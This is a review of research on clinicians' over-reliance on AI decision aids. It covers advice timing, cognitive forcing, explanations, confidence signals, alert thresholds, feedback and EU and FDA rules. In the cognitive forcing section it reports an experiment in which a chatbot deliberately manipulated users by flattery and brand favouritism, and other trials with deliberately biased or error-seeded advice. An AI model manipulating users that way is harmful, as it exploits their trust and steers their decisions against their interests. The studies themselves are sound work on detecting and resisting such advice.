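Almost any measure that makes people warier of an aid will lead them to reject some right advice as well as some wrong advice. In the Barrett's trial, the endoscopists took bad advice 20 times and good advice 86 times. Halving both numbers would have prevented 10 errors and 43 corrections. To do more good than harm, a new procedure would have had to reduce acceptance of bad advice by a percentage more than four times as large as the reduction for good advice. Yet most tests of such measures report either a single combined score or only how people responded to wrong advice.

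### Whether the clinician or the AI goes first

If a doctor forms her own view before she sees an aid's advice, the advice can't anchor that view. But she may then defend her view against advice that is right.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 American physicians consult an AI either before or after answering. They used a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case itself, then compare its analysis with the physician's, listing where they agreed and criticising each diagnosis. One group of 27 saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other 43 answered first, using conventional resources such as Google and medical references, then gave the AI the case and their answers, and could then revise those answers. The written cases and scoring were the same as in the trial by Goh and colleagues, in which access to GPT-4 had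 made no clear difference.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians who saw the AI second | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

No separate group worked without the AI. The 75 per cent is the average for the first answers of the 43 physicians who saw the AI second, so their gain of about 7 points includes any improvement they would have made on a second look without the AI.

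Physicians who saw the AI first scored 3.0 points higher overall, which was not a clear difference (95 per cent confidence interval -1.7 to 7.6). They scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI's analysis might have anchored them more strongly, which would help when the AI outperforms unaided physicians and do harm when it is wrong. Everett and colleagues did not insert errors or report separate results for right and wrong advice, so we can't tell from the trial whether either order reduced acceptance of wrong advice or rejection of right advice.

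It does show that the AI sometimes made answers worse. Among physicians who saw it second, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. Eleven of the falls were by a single point out of four, whereas 29 of the rises were by two points or more.

Asking the physician to go first also weakened the AI's advice. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 3 per cent of the time when it had not received them and 48 per cent of the time when it had, even though it was instructed to disregard them. A physician may take this agreement for confirmation when the AI has partly repeated her own answer. Designers could avoid the problem by giving the AI only the case and showing its analysis after the physician has committed to her own diagnoses.

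Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the improvement over the earlier trial. They may be right, but nobody randomly assigned physicians to the plain or the customised version. Every physician in the new study also had to paste in the whole case, which some in the earlier trial may not have done, and 8 per cent of the new participants were using generative AI for the first time, compared with 32 per cent in the earlier trial.

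Other research on timing has found similar results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues cite work in which diagnostic aids' suggestions improved accuracy if physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis but did little if they came later. Delaying an aid's advice until professionals have formed their own view may therefore reduce some of its benefit as well as some of its harm.

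Hospitals might still prefer that order for other reasons. Mock jurors were less likely to blame a radiologist who had read the scan once before seeing the AI's result, and patients seem to prefer this order too. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people's aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the physician looked at its output only after making her own assessment. However, among physicians who followed the instructions in Everett's trial, cases took longer with the AI second, about 12 minutes compared with 10.5 with the AI first.

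### Making people think before they accept advice

Requiring people to decide before they see the advice is one form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick acceptance and makes people reason. Other forms make the user wait or write down why the advice might be wrong. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes early research in which people relied less on wrong suggestions when they had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong than when they only read an explanation of it. But users found the most effective versions frustrating and cumbersome, which is a problem in clinics where staff already resent extra clicks.

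More recent tests have gone less well. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people made decisions while chatting with an AI that tried to manipulate them, for instance by flattering them or favouring a brand. Participants without protection followed 71.7 per cent of its manipulative recommendations. A warning they could dismiss, shown at the moment of manipulation, cut this to 53.7 per cent. When people had to write a reply to the same warning, they followed 63.0 per cent, which did not differ significantly from either figure. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from requiring a reply, but the results show no sign of one.

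The paper also cites an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues, with 373 participants, in which three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to protect people from biased AI advice about mental health emergencies.

The results may be mixed partly because people respond differently to being made to think. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites earlier findings that cognitive forcing helps people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't. Another possible reason, which *AI Watchdog* suggests but does not test, is that writing a reply distracts people from the message they are supposed to examine.

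These experiments mostly measured how people responded to bad advice. In *AI Watchdog*, every recommendation that counted toward the results was manipulative, so a warning that made people distrust all advice would have looked as successful as one that made them distrust only bad advice.

Having people decide before they see the advice is harder to evaluate than the other forms, because most experiments on reliance already require it. In clinics that display advice immediately, people may therefore follow wrong advice more often, and reject right advice less often, than published rates suggest. To measure the effect, researchers would need to randomly assign people either to decide first or to see the advice from the start, and show both groups a known mixture of right and wrong advice.

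### Explanations

An explanation lets the professional check the reasons behind a decision aid's advice. In principle, this should reduce both over-reliance and mistaken rejection, because the quality of the reasons helps her tell right advice from wrong.

A 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues cast doubt on this for AI that reads images. According to The Hospitalist, they randomly assigned 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to see an AI's predictions with or without explanations. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail. Some predictions came from a model that the researchers had systematically biased.

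AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time on their own. The standard model raised this to 75.9 per cent without explanations and 77.4 per cent with them. The biased model lowered it to 61.7 per cent without explanations and 63.9 per cent with them. Explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased advice, and that gain could have been due to chance. Two-thirds of the participants had not known that an AI could be biased in this way, and the explanations did little to reveal the bias.

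Explanations of an image-reading AI's predictions have not clearly helped specialists either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans first without AI, then with an AI's prediction, then with a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with the prediction. It rose to 88.5 per cent with the map, but this further increase was not statistically significant.

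Language models can produce written explanations, which ought to be easier to check. Spitzer and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases to diagnose, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI. The other groups received from GPT-4 either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

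The last two columns of the table show the share of cases in which the radiologist's final diagnosis matched GPT-4's. A range means that Spitzer and colleagues reported separate figures for sound and faulty explanations.

| Format of the advice | Cases GPT-4 got right (of 20) | Gain over no AI (percentage points) | Matched GPT-4 when it was right | Matched GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
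| Diagnosis only | 15 | 5.0 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 13 | 2.5 | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 | 12.2 | 91–94% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians spot and correct the model's errors. The table supports this only when the reasoning is compared with the list of five. Radiologists who saw the reasoning agreed with the model's wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation. They agreed more often with its correct diagnoses, so the reasoning may have made them less likely to reject good advice without making them less likely to accept bad advice.

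The radiologists also may not have been examining GPT-4's reasoning. When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis by faulty steps, they agreed with it 94 per cent of the time, slightly more often than when the steps were sound.

Some of the gain came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made its answers correct more often. Step-by-step reasoning still did better when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the advice was correct, but its advantage was no longer significant when they compared only cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. The radiologists also did not record a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so we can't tell how many of those who matched a wrong answer would have made the same mistake alone.

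When the advice was wrong, doctors did worst with the list of five diagnoses, although they are taught to think in such lists. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop looking for a sixth. The comparison is imperfect because the wrong advice covered partly different cases in each of the three formats, and some wrong diagnoses are more tempting than others.

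Partial explanations, which leave people to work out the rest, reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, but full explanations reduced it more. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* compared them in two experiments with 264 and 210 participants. The tasks were finding the shortest path through a network and correcting spelling and grammar. People can check such answers for themselves, which may be why explanations worked better on these tasks than on chest X-rays.

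Changing the wording of advice may improve reliance more than explaining the advice does. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Without an AI, their decisions showed no racial or religious bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same AI only attached a descriptive flag to the case, their decisions stayed unbiased.

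This fits McLaughlin and Spiess's idea that people are reluctant to reject an explicit recommendation. But people can ignore correct flags as well as biased ones, so a hospital would want to know how much good advice its staff would disregard if it switched from recommendations to flags.

### Confidence signals

The endoscopists had reason to trust the AI less when its shading flickered, but many did not use that clue. A confidence signal makes such a clue explicit, so users can see which advice to check.

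In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi and colleagues tested a behavioral nudge with 72 physicians trained in AI. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could open a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the recommendations. Every physician received the same mix of sound and flawed advice, but only one group also received the nudge, a prompt shown with the advice.

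At the top of the panel, the prompt showed physicians how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, to remind them that it makes mistakes. Beside each recommendation, it showed a percentage and a traffic light for that case. To produce these, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself) each rated its confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour.

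| Colour | Average confidence of the three models |
|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's usual accuracy |
| Orange | Above its usual accuracy but below 100% |
| Green | 100% |

Physicians who saw the prompt scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is some of the better evidence for any measure against automation bias, because the participants were physicians, they were randomly assigned, and the graders did not know who had seen the prompt.

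The trial can't show which part of the prompt worked, because one group saw both parts and the other saw neither. The traffic light may have produced the whole effect by sending physicians back to the flawed recommendations. Or the accuracy figure may have made them check every recommendation more carefully, in which case a hospital could avoid the expense of running three models on each case. Separating their effects would take two more groups, one shown only the accuracy figure and one shown only the traffic light.

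The published result also combines scores from cases with flawed and sound recommendations. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, the prompt raised scores on those cases by about 15 points. But a green light may also have persuaded physicians to accept sound advice they would otherwise have rejected. Both changes would be welcome, but they have different implications for an aid that is nearly always right.

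A larger doubt is that the researchers inserted the errors themselves, so the three models were checking mistakes that none of them had made. In practice, the mistakes would be ChatGPT's own, and GPT-5.1 would be rating its own answer. The other two models may have been trained on similar data and make some of the same mistakes. The signal could then turn green on the errors that are hardest to notice, and a physician who had learned to check less carefully when the signal was green would be worse off than with no signal.

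Clinicians may also prefer a colour to a number. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched 12 clinicians work through complex cases and found that they disliked probabilistic language. In open-ended chats, the clinicians tended to scan the model's answer for one confirming detail and move on. They engaged more critically when a visual display laid out the reasoning, or when they had to address the model as a specialist and write it a formal clinical note. The sample was small, and the researchers did not measure whether the extra engagement improved decisions.

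### Fewer and better-sorted alerts

Removing some alerts changes which advice professionals see. This should mainly make them reject correct advice less often, if they pay more attention to the alerts that remain.

In the earlier hypothetical example, software monitors 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have a dangerous complication. If the hospital raises the alert threshold, the software might flag 60 per cent of patients with the complication instead of 80 per cent, and wrongly flag 3 per cent of the others instead of 10 per cent.

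| | Original threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True warnings | 16 | 12 |
| False warnings | 98 | 29 |
| Share of warnings that are true | 14% | 29% |
| Patients with the complication but no warning | 4 | 8 |
| Found if the doctor checks half of the warnings | 8 | 6 |
| Found if she checks 90 per cent | 14.4 | 10.8 |

With the higher threshold, the doctor finds fewer patients than before if she still checks only half of the warnings. She has to check at least two-thirds of them to find as many. If she checks 90 per cent, she finds almost three more than before, and the checking takes her about three hours instead of nearly five. The higher threshold also doubles the number of patients the software misses, which matters if she takes the absence of a warning as reassurance.

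There is little evidence that people change how they respond to decision aids. Pharmacists overrode a smaller share of alerts after their hospital removed irrelevant ones, but the share could have fallen even if they read the remaining alerts as they had before.

Tiering keeps the less important alerts but makes them less intrusive, for instance by moving them to a side panel, so a busy doctor can skip them without skipping the useful ones. A hospital can decide which alerts to demote by having reviewers judge, for a sample of each type, whether doctors were right to override them.

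At the hospital with three levels of prescription alert, mandatory alerts stopped far more prescriptions than reminders did. These figures measure how often doctors complied, but not how many of the stopped prescriptions were dangerous. A wrong mandatory alert does more harm than a wrong reminder because the doctor has less freedom to ignore it.

### Training and feedback on overrides

The simplest form of training is a warning given before people see the advice. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments with medical tasks and concludes that telling people about an AI's biases and errors reduced how much of its bias they adopted. If the result of Skitka's experiment with pairs applies here, such training may reduce errors of commission but not errors of omission.

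Flawed advice can still mislead doctors after a longer course. The physicians in Qazi's first trial did worse when they received it, despite 20 hours of training. In the study by Hayden and colleagues, some medical students ranked diagnoses less accurately after consulting the chatbot, although they had just attended a lecture on what AI can and can't do. Neither study had an untrained group for comparison.

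Feedback after a decision shows professionals whether they were right to depart from the advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a proposal for breast imaging in which radiologists record their impression before they see the AI's, and teaching then concentrates on the cases where the two disagreed. The proposal is sensible because reliance matters when the two disagree, and because it preserves the radiologist's first judgement, which most hospitals never collect.

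Participants in the studies by Choudhury and by Vinas got feedback after every case but still trusted a lot of advice that was wrong or meaningless. Neither study had a group without feedback, so the feedback may have helped somewhat.

The effect of feedback depends on which decisions it covers. If the endoscopists in the Barrett's trial had received reports only on their overrides, they would have learned that 165 of 220 were wrong, and would reasonably have started to override less. They would not have learned about the 99 decisions in which they and the AI were both wrong. A hospital that wants to reduce both mistaken overrides and these shared errors therefore has to check a sample of accepted advice too, and of cases where the aid raised no alarm.

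Giving staff feedback only after harmful overrides would be even worse. They would learn that overriding the aid is dangerous without hearing about the times it helped. It would also add to the penalty for overriding, which already makes some staff follow advice they think is wrong.

### What European and American rules ask for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to remain aware of what the article calls automation bias, the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", particularly when a system gives recommendations for human decisions. They must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it.

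These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring and the courts, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software, but a 2016 law exempts some decision aids for health professionals. To qualify, an aid must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not have to rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, so most of the aids that radiologists and endoscopists use are not exempt.

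The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, recommends that software support such a review by describing in plain language what information it used, how it arrives at its recommendations and what its known limitations are. The FDA does not consider review realistic when a decision is too urgent to leave time for it. The revision also relaxed the FDA's position on aids that give a single recommendation instead of a list of options, if only one option is clinically appropriate. The radiologists in Spitzer's study followed wrong advice most often when it came as a list, which offers some support for that change.

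Both sets of rules concern what users are able to do, but people in these experiments often didn't do what they could. Lyell's medical students could open a drug reference from inside the alert, yet most withheld the safe drug after a false alert. An aid that worked the same way could still satisfy a requirement for independent review.

Reported awareness is an equally uncertain guide to behaviour. *AI Watchdog* found that the warning reduced how much manipulative advice people followed, but did not increase their reported awareness of manipulation, and 80 per cent of all participants never flagged a manipulative message. A regulator who judged the warning by users' reported awareness would have concluded that it had failed.

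Neither Article 14 nor the FDA's exemption limits how often users may follow wrong advice, or calls for a comparison of their decisions with and without the aid. Article 14 does not mention rejecting right advice, although the endoscopists lost far more accuracy that way. A right to review the basis of a recommendation does not help a doctor when the aid misses the problem and recommends nothing. A developer could test for these errors before release by giving users a known mixture of right advice, wrong advice and missed problems, and recording what they decide with and without the aid.
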